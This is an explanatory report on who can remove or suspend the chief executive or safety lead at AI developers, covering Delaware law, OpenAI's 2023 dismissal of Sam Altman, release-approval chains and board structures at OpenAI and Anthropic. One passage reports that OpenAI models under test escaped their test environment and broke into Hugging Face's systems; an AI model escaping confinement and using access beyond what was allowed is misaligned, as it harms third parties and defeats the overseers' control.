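# Removing or Suspending the Chief Executive or Safety Lead of an AI Developer: Grounds, Procedures and Oversight

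## The offices, the bodies above them, and the ways a leader can lose a post

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models and decides who may use them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among the best known. SpaceX owns another developer, xAI. Like other companies, they have a chief executive and a board of directors above the chief executive. Unlike most, they publish documents describing how their products might help someone cause mass death, and their own managers judge whether a product is safe enough to release. People other than shareholders therefore have an interest in who can dismiss those managers and on what grounds.

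### The chief executive and the safety lead

The chief executive runs the company day to day, chooses the other senior managers and answers to the board. The safety lead is the senior person responsible for the developer's safety work or for applying its safety framework. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer says what dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

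Titles for the safety lead vary, even within one company. OpenAI has had a head of preparedness, who deals with the most severe risks, and a head of safety systems. It advertised the preparedness post in December 2025 with a base salary of $550,000 plus equity, for work that feeds directly into decisions about whether and how to release models (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke was head of safety systems from 2024 until July 2026, and that his work covered both training models to behave as intended and testing them for dangerous abilities.

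These posts have modest formal powers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, lists both heads among the people who may propose changes to it, but the legal department runs the process. Neither head decides whether to release a model.

### Who decides whether a model is released

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test a model before release for three kinds of dangerous ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the acceleration of AI research itself. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Staff also report on the planned safeguards,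 and the group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the conditions of release.

The advisory group's recommendation is not binding. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. That person may decide without consulting the group, which, in the framework's word, cannot "filibuster". The chief executive also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms and can decline to reappoint them.

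The framework allows the board to reverse a release decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised itself into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company that the Foundation controls, OpenAI Group. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which was a condition of the state not objecting to the reorganisation, places the committee in the Foundation. It confirms that the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

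The committee has made some use of its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had twice formally requested a delay and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, described the testimony as encouraging but thin, since the reasons for the delays are not public. It added that the committee's members are part-time and that there is no public sign that they have staff. I also think requests that nobody resisted are weak evidence of what would happen if a chief executive refused one.

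Practice in late 2026 is a little less clear than the framework's text. In September OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Saachi Jain, Heidecke's successor as head of safety systems, explained publicly that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Under the framework, the decision lay with Altman or a delegate. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its determinations "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which leaves open how many of them are. The chain may also change soon, because OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework.

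Anthropic divides the decision differently in at least one situation. If it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The Trust is a body of financially disinterested trustees who elect a majority of the directors. The position is less clear for ordinary releases. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board.

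The power to stop a model can reduce the need to dismiss the person who wants to release it. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the framework, welcomed the board's override because it gave directors "options other than firing the CEO". The California memorandum gives the Safety and Security Committee an approval right over company actions "relating to safety and security" and does not mention hiring or firing. OpenAI has not published its reading of these words, so it is unclear whether the phrase covers dismissing the safety lead.

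### Who appoints and removes whom

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. A public benefit corporation is a Delaware for-profit company whose directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. OpenAI's charter goes further on safety and security, since the California memorandum requires the directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profit, when they deal with those issues.

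This form of company changes what directors must weigh when deciding whether to keep a chief executive, but not who decides. Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts the company's business under the direction of the board. Section 142 covers officers, who hold senior posts created by the bylaws or a board resolution. The bylaws or the board set each officer's term, and the officer serves until a successor takes over or until "earlier resignation or removal". The section lists no grounds for removal and provides no notice period or right to a hearing. Any such protection has to come from the company's own documents or the officer's contract.

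The board normally has the power to remove officers, and shareholders cannot easily take it over. The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Gorman v. Salamone*, describes a 2015 case in which a Delaware court struck down a bylaw letting shareholders remove officers. The court reasoned that the bylaw interfered with one of the directors' most important functions. Shareholders can hold this power only if the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, expressly grants it.

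Shareholders do control the board. Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, with or without cause (cause being a serious fault that the remover must show). But if the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause unless the certificate provides otherwise. If one class of shares elects certain directors, only that class votes on removing them without cause, and AI developers have used this provision to create their special voting rules. Directors cannot vote a colleague off the board, a rule that the Delaware Court of Chancery repeated in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), as Mondaq's *Removal of directors of a Delaware corporation* explains.

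### A seat, an office and a job

One person can be a company's chief executive, director and employee, and can lose each position separately. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. A board vote to remove him as chief executive would leave him a director. The Foundation decides whether to remove him from the Group board. His employment contract determines what the company owes him if his employment ends.

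The separation can lead to a fight in which each side holds a real power. Eldon Klaassen was chief executive of Allegro Development, a Delaware company, and owned nearly all its common stock, which carried a majority of the votes. The board voted to remove him as chief executive and installed Raymond Hood. Klaassen then signed a written consent, as shareholder, that purported to remove two directors and fill the vacancies with people he chose. He also sued for a ruling that he was still chief executive. In *Klaassen v. Allegro*, Laster (2013) had to decide separately whether the board had validly removed Klaassen from office and whether Klaassen had validly changed the board. A board can therefore dismiss a chief executive who controls the votes, but the directors may soon lose their own seats.

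Safety leads usually lose the post but stay at the company, or lose it because the role has shrunk. OpenAI moved its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to another role in the company in mid-2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, one of the executives who took over the work, later moved to lead the company's recruiting. By the end of 2025 the post had no permanent holder, according to SiliconANGLE.

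### Four ways of losing a post

Removal means ending a person's tenure in an office against their will. Suppose the board of Larch, an invented developer, votes five to two to end its chief executive's tenure that evening, although she asked to stay. She loses the office for good, but she keeps her board seat until the shareholders act and is free to run another company the next morning.

Suspension temporarily takes away an officer's powers while someone establishes the facts or a decision is pending. For example, an engineer at Larch reports that the safety lead signed off a test report knowing that results were missing. The board withdraws his authority to sign such reports for thirty days, keeps him on full pay, and asks outside lawyers to read the correspondence. During that time he is still the safety lead, and nobody has found that he did anything wrong. After the thirty days, the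 board restores his authority or removes him.

Disqualification is a ban on holding office, imposed by a regulator or a court, that also applies at other companies. For example, a judge finds that Larch's former chief executive lied to investors and bars her from serving as an officer or director of any listed company for five years. She had already left Larch, so the order only limits her future appointments. Larch's board could not have imposed or waived the ban.

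Resignation under pressure is the hardest of the four to detect from outside. Larch's chief executive tells the safety lead on a Friday that his post will be eliminated on Monday, and offers six months' pay if he submits a resignation letter first. He does, the company thanks him for his service, and the file contains no vote, grounds or finding. Delaware law allows an officer to resign at any time on written notice, without giving a reason, so the paperwork looks the same as it would for a willing departure. Often only two people know what would have happened if the officer had refused to resign.

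Reorganisation fits none of the four neatly. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, a research executive with the newly created title of vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Jain took over as interim. Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Her account does not establish that anyone pushed Heidecke out. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team and split the work by subject among existing teams. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denied disbanding it and said the leaders for each subject reported to Jain. On either version, nobody appears to have lost a job, and management rearranged the work without having to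 prove anything against anyone.

### Too hard to remove, and too easy

These cases suggest that a chief executive may be too hard to remove and a safety lead too easy. The board has the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but a founder may control the votes that elect the board, and staff and investors may side with the person dismissed. They did so when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. Directors who expect a dismissal to be reversed have reason not to try, even on good grounds.

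A safety lead may be too easy to remove. The post need not be an office under section 142, and if it isn't, the board has no vote to take and a more senior manager can reassign the holder or change the job by memo. The chief executive whose release the safety lead has advised against may have the most reason to do so. Safety staff below the lead are similarly exposed. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies after OpenAI had fired them from its safety staff.

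There are reasons to leave both posts roughly as they are. A chief executive whom directors could dismiss on a rumour would struggle to sustain a long safety programme, and protecting an incompetent safety lead's job does not make a company safer. But the difficulty of removing a chief executive and the ease of removing a safety lead need different remedies. A rule that made all senior dismissals harder would protect the safety lead but also entrench the chief executive, and a rule that made them all easier would loosen the chief executive's hold on the post but leave the safety lead less protected.

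## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

Most of the evidence that a chief executive is too hard to remove comes from one case. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The board gave almost no reasons at the time. Directors and executives gave many more later, in interviews and under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. In that case Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose and asked the court to remove Altman, but a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

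### The board and its powers

In 2023 the six directors of a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the whole organisation, including the for-profit subsidiary that sold ChatGPT. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three had no job or shares there: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

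OpenAI, Inc. had no shareholders, and its directors could vote a colleague off the board, which the directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot do. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* describes bylaws from January 2016 under which a majority could add or remove directors. According to AIPressRoom, the majority could do so at any time, without notice and with or without cause. Four votes were therefore enough to remove Altman from both his office and his seat. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no vote. Altman had presented the board's power over him as a safeguard, saying in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quoted the remark after his return.

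The four votes had only recently become available. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had thought it was not feasible until a series of departures left the board with a majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

### From Friday to Wednesday

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document, which became public as a trial exhibit.

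The board told Altman of his dismissal the next day on a video call that did not include Brockman, its chair. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard one minute before the public did, according to Confino (2023). In an announcement on OpenAI's website, the board said that after "a deliberative review process" it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered its work, and that it no longer had confidence in him (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no example of his lack of candour. The board also removed Brockman as chair but said he would stay on as president. He quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed reports of three more departures, including that of the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

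On Saturday, news outlets reported that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back. Over the weekend, the company told staff that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything in its financial, business, safety or security practices. It blamed a "breakdown in communications" (MacLellan, 2023, *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*).

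Sutskever testified that directors also held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies. He said the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised, and that Toner had been the director most supportive of a merger. Toner publicly disputed his account, Marketing AI Institute reported.

On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning. At about half past two Altman asked her whether things were going well or badly, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." She told him the directors had explained their reasons to her. The messages also show that she had already rehired him, which an interim chief executive could do without a board vote, and that she hoped Nadella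 could "help undo this".

Microsoft announced on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The same day, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them all of jobs. They said the directors' handling of Altman's dismissal had "jeopardized all of this work", and they objected to Murati's replacement. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) counts nearly 670 signatures from about 700 employees, while Confino reports more than 700 from roughly 750. Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed.

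Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle, and on Wednesday Altman and Brockman returned as chief executive and president. But neither regained his board seat, and Altman remained off the board for the next few months. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. Altman and Taylor told staff that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer and that a committee of the board would oversee an independent review.

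### The reasons the directors gave later

Toner gave the fullest account. In May 2024 she told the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had not informed the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. In her trial deposition she attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" involving "honesty and candor" rather than any single act, according to the trial notes of Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She said she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being told little. McCauley described "a culture of lying, a culture of deceit" and said the directors were not confident that they knew enough to make informed decisions, Courthouse News reported.

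In the most specific allegation, Murati testified that Altman had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models for safety before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when a lawyer asked whether she thought he was telling the truth. McCauley also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the legal position on a model she identified as GPT-4 Turbo.

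Sutskever had put this allegation and many others in writing before the vote. The independent directors asked him for supporting material, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He said he did not send the memo to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear".

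OpenAI's lawyer spent much of the deposition on how Sutskever had gathered the evidence. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. He had not checked with other people named in the memo either. When asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He added that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters, and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation. He also said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

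Murati, McCauley and the memo all support the safety-review allegation, but Murati was the memo's source for it, and McCauley, who had read the memo, may also have relied on Murati's account. The allegation could be true even if Murati is its only source.

Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos". But she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She called her concerns "completely management related".

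Altman told the jury that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal". According to Quartz (2026), he said the board had given little reason for it beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming with directors. Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that when Musk's lawyer questioned him about the directors' accusations of dishonesty, he mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations.

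### The WilmerHale review

The review that Altman and Taylor had promised began on 8 December 2023, when a special committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings a few paragraphs long, but not the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024).

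WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and that the board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The old directors had not expected to destabilise the company and had thought the dismissal would ease its management problems. WilmerHale also found that they had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

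Altman's supporters and critics can both cite the WilmerHale summary. Its finding that his conduct did not mandate removal does not show that the directors were wrong, because a board with discretion to dismiss can do so without being compelled to. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman misled the directors about the safety review or anything else. WilmerHale ruled out safety as the motive, but the directors' later testimony partly concerned what Altman said about safety checks. These are compatible if the directors objected to being misled rather than to the model.

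The choice of reviewers is also open to question. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and the staff letter demanding his return had proposed Taylor as a director. Sutskever, whom WilmerHale interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence but had been too far from the investigation to judge it. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that her biggest worry was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. She is hardly neutral, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her concern is fair because nobody outside OpenAI can check the summary against the report.

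After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and restored his board seat. It also added three directors, adopted new governance guidelines and opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

### Did the board have good reason?

A defender of the dismissal could argue that the directors' job was to supervise the company on behalf of a public mission, and that they could not do it if the chief executive controlled what they knew. Several people who had worked closely with Altman described this fault under oath, and WilmerHale confirmed that it was the board's real reason. On this view, the directors had a sound ground for the dismissal but handled it badly. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor, told MacLellan at the time that they may have made the right call but undermined their own goals with poor execution.

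Those who think the directors were wrong to dismiss him can point to weaknesses in the evidence. Much of it came second-hand from an executive who did not want Altman dismissed, and the man who compiled it changed sides within three days. Some of the best-known examples are also weaker than they sound. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* notes that the model behind ChatGPT had been publicly available since March 2022 and that nobody foresaw the product's popularity. On that argument, launching ChatGPT without notifying the board would show misconduct only if Altman had broken a rule or expectation that the board had set, and nobody has made one public. Zilis testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice, but this does not show that directors had told Altman beforehand what they expected.

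Personal conflict may also have played a part. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever recalled, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He testified that he had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and that at least at one point he had supported her leaving. A director at risk of losing her seat might have had a reason to act first. The law firm Foley & Lardner considered whether the directors had acted to entrench themselves, and concluded from the available reports that none stood to benefit personally.

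The evidence suggests that the directors had a serious ground for dismissing Altman but had not properly tested it. A chief executive who repeatedly misleads the board gives it good reason to replace him, and more than one person testified that Altman did so. Before acting, though, the directors could have learned much more about their most damaging example by asking Kwon and checking whether the model had gone through the review.

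### Could any dismissal have held?

Some observers think the board's reasons for dismissing Altman hardly mattered, because the directors lacked the practical power to remove him. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker. Foley & Lardner's lawyers distinguished the board's legal power from Altman's actual power, which came from the staff and investors who backed him.

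Employees stood to lose money because the dismissal derailed a planned purchase of their shares, to be led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. OpenAI also depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models, as Fortune (2023) reported. Once Microsoft had offered every employee a job, they could leave together and continue similar work under Altman, and the directors could not stop them. Even Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, testified that she had understood Altman's return to be the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating, according to Sarkari Forms.

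The timing suggests that the board's defeat was not certain from the start. Brockman and three others left on Friday, but the mass letter came only on Monday, after two days of unexplained reversals, a second interim chief executive and Microsoft's offer. The signatories complained about the process, and Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". But people with shares to sell might well prefer to present their objection as one of principle, so the complaints don't prove that a better process would have satisfied them. Still, Sutskever said he had expected staff not to feel strongly either way. If he was even partly right about their mood on Friday, the directors had a short time to persuade them.

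### The steps the board skipped

The directors could have suspended Altman instead of dismissing him, perhaps by putting him on paid leave for a month while outside lawyers checked the memo. Staff would then have had no final decision to overturn, and the board could have restored him without resigning. But Toner told *The TED AI Show* that the directors kept their plan from Altman because they believed he would "pull out all the stops" to prevent them from reaching a decision if he had any inkling of it. The likely vote count supports that concern. Altman and Brockman would both have kept their board seats during a suspension unless the directors also removed them. If Sutskever had then changed sides, as he did within three days, the vote would have been three to three. Suspension would have led to a better-informed decision, but quite possibly one that kept Altman in his post.

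Giving Altman a chance to reply would have carried similar risks, but the directors could have reduced them. They could have first looked for records of whether GPT-4 Turbo had been through the safety review, then sent Altman a few written questions on the day they meant to act. They would have avoided relying on a false allegation if he had a good answer, and would have had a clear example to show the staff if he gave a false one. It is doubtful that this would have saved the dismissal, but the directors could have defended it much better.

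As far as the public record shows, the directors did not try to negotiate Altman's departure before announcing it. In their overnight texts, he told Murati he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". He wrote this under pressure while pushing for his reinstatement, so it is weak evidence that he would have accepted a quiet exit on Thursday.

Witnesses at the trial also accused the board of following bad legal advice. Experts thought poor governance was the more likely explanation, according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*. AIChief's *Still Watching Tasha McCauley's Deposition?* leaves open whether the directors sought legal advice on the dismissal at all. If they did, the advice was probably sound on the question of their powers, since WilmerHale later found that they had acted within them. They seem to have lacked advice on how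 staff, investors and Microsoft would respond. Toner did hear from one lawyer during the crisis, but he worked for the company, and she described his approach to her as an "intimidation" tactic, according to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*.

Warning Microsoft earlier might have spared the board some hostility, since Nadella said publicly that "surprises are bad". But it would also have given Microsoft, Altman's most powerful ally, time to organise, so it is hard to say whether it would have helped.

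A prepared explanation would probably have made more difference. The directors had reasons that they went through in detail with Murati on Sunday, but staff had only one sentence about candour and a memo denying misconduct. An explanation with two or three checked examples might not have won over most employees, but it would have given those with doubts about Altman something to cite. But the directors could hardly publish their examples without exposing Murati, who had supplied most of them.

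The board's most damaging omission was probably its failure to secure a successor who would defend the decision. Murati took the job on Friday without having committed herself to the board's case. Toner testified that Murati would stay on as interim chief only if the directors could "legitimize" the dismissal, and did not see that her own support would legitimise it. In testimony quoted by Field, Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had agreed beforehand to tell the staff what she had told Sutskever, they would have heard the case from an executive many of them trusted, and Microsoft would have had a credible person to work with. She might have refused, since she later said she wanted Altman to stay. In that case the directors would have learned on Thursday, before announcing anything, that their main source would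 not support them.

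## Who can dismiss the chief executive at OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX

In November 2023 four votes were enough to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive and as a director, because the board appointed the officers and also chose its own members. At most companies the board can dismiss the chief executive, but other people elect the directors. Those people can replace a board that refuses to dismiss the chief executive, or one that, like Allegro's, has just dismissed someone they want to keep. A count of votes therefore has to cover both groups. OpenAI has since divided the two powers between two boards with largely the same members. Anthropic has given outside trustees most of the power to elect directors, and SpaceX has concentrated power in Elon Musk.

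### OpenAI's two-thirds rule

OpenAI made its chief executive harder to dismiss when it reorganised in October 2025. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough, but the new bylaws require the votes of two thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors. Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire*, attributes this account to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor. Schizer testified as an expert for Musk in *Musk v. Altman*, but on this point he was describing a written rule.

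The number of votes depends on the size of the board, which grew in 2026. In May, OpenAI Group had seven voting directors, of whom only Altman was an employee. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that David Vélez and Robin Vince joined in July. If nobody has left since then, eight nonemployee directors now have a vote.

| | May 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting directors, including Altman | 7 | 9 |
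| Nonemployee directors | 6 | 8 |
| Votes needed under the two-thirds rule | 4 | 6 |
| Nonemployee directors who can block a dismissal | 3 | 3 |
| Votes needed if an ordinary majority of the board decided | 4 | 5 |

On these figures, the higher threshold made no difference in May, since four nonemployee directors had to agree either way. Since July it has required one extra vote. Schizer concluded that Altman needed the support of only two directors besides himself to stay. That does not follow from the rule as Drecksler reports it, because if two of six directors opposed dismissal, the other four would be exactly two thirds. It would follow if the bylaws require more than two thirds, or if Altman's own vote counts. With eight nonemployee directors, a dismissal needs six votes on any of these readings.

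The change in who votes may matter as much as the threshold. Excluding employees helps the board in one respect, because the chief executive cannot vote for himself or count on senior colleagues who depend on him. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, no longer has a vote because he sits only on the Foundation's board. Under the old structure, every director of the nonprofit could vote on the chief executive.

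It is also unclear whether an ordinary majority of directors could repeal the two-thirds rule and then dismiss the chief executive with fewer votes. That depends on who may amend the bylaws, and by what vote. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) does not settle this, because it requires the Foundation's approval for a bylaw change only if the change would disproportionately harm the Foundation's own class of shares.

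### Going through the Foundation

The Foundation has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. OpenAI accepted these terms from both states that reviewed the reorganisation, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them first among its conditions. The Foundation therefore cannot dismiss Altman as chief executive itself, but it can replace directors who refuse to do so. The California agreement requires 21 days' notice to the Attorney General before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens its special shares, but this requirement does not cover replacing directors.

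The two boards have nearly the same members, which weakens this power. Every director of OpenAI Group also sits on the Foundation's board. The Foundation's board has only two other members, Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to Stokel-Walker. Both states had required a second Foundation-only director within a year of the reorganisation, and OpenAI appointed Christiano about a month before the deadline.

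Kolter and Christiano can change the result. If four of the eight nonemployee directors want to dismiss Altman and four do not, the motion fails by two votes on OpenAI Group's board. On the Foundation's board, which would have eleven members, the same four plus Kolter and Christiano make six, a majority. The six could remove three of the opponents from OpenAI Group's board, leaving five nonemployee directors there, four of whom would vote for dismissal.

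This assumes that the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, as the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws allowed, and that six directors are willing to take this step against colleagues who would stay on the Foundation's board and might sue. The threat could still be persuasive in a private conversation.

Critics doubt that the Foundation would use its power. The campaign Not For Private Gain argued in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless". Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI agreed that directors who serve on both boards would take annual training on their different duties to each, which is a modest answer to that worry.

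The campaign's 2026 report adds that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. This does not make them OpenAI employees, so both count towards the two thirds. OpenAI Group's own board decides whether such a tie compromises a director's independence.

Investors have a small say in removals. Shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares after the reorganisation. If every share counts equally, removing a director whom the Foundation supported would take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement. Removing directors could therefore at most help investors delay a chief executive's dismissal. In 2023, the chief executive they supported was reinstated without a shareholder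 vote.

These arrangements may change when OpenAI lists its shares, reportedly in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's right to appoint and remove directors, and the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its powers, will remain in force after the listing.

### Stopping a release instead

OpenAI's agreements with the two states include detailed protections for the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. The committee's chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings. The chair must receive whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything they are told about safety. OpenAI must notify the California Attorney General before making material changes to the committee's authority.

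OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, and this rule might also apply to some dismissals. If the chief executive had misled the committee about a safety test, whether to keep him would arguably be a safety issue, and the directors would then have to disregard the effect on the share price. His lawyers would probably answer that hiring and firing officers is ordinary business, and the agreement's wording could support either side.

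The committee has formally requested a delay twice, but it seems to slow releases more often than that. Kolter testified that on many other occasions it had asked for more data before its final review, and that this had delayed the model. He did not say how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about.

The committee's power to halt releases does not cover everything that can go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No release was pending, so the committee had none to halt. It could have required other precautions if it had known that models had already escaped confinement, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence on whether anyone had told it. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation. The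 committee's members are part-time directors who depend on management for information, as the 2023 board did.

### Anthropic's four seats out of seven

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors and can remove them, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. In late 2023 a spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). The prospectus for Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 does not give the Trust that power either, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It also denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

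To have Amodei dismissed, the trustees would therefore first have to fill their four seats with people prepared to dismiss him. Those four could then outvote the other three directors, assuming the board dismisses officers by ordinary majority, the usual rule in Delaware.

The Trust's appointees form a majority of the board only when the Trust fills its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), examines the company's charter as it stood in early October, before the listing. One of the Trust's four directors had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. That left Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan as the directors chosen by the Trust. The other three were Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected.

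If those six had split evenly on dismissing Amodei, the motion would have failed. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, but not where he had a conflict of interest. If he had left the meeting because of such a conflict, three of the remaining five votes would have been enough. So one empty seat can determine whether the Trust's directors need votes from the other directors.

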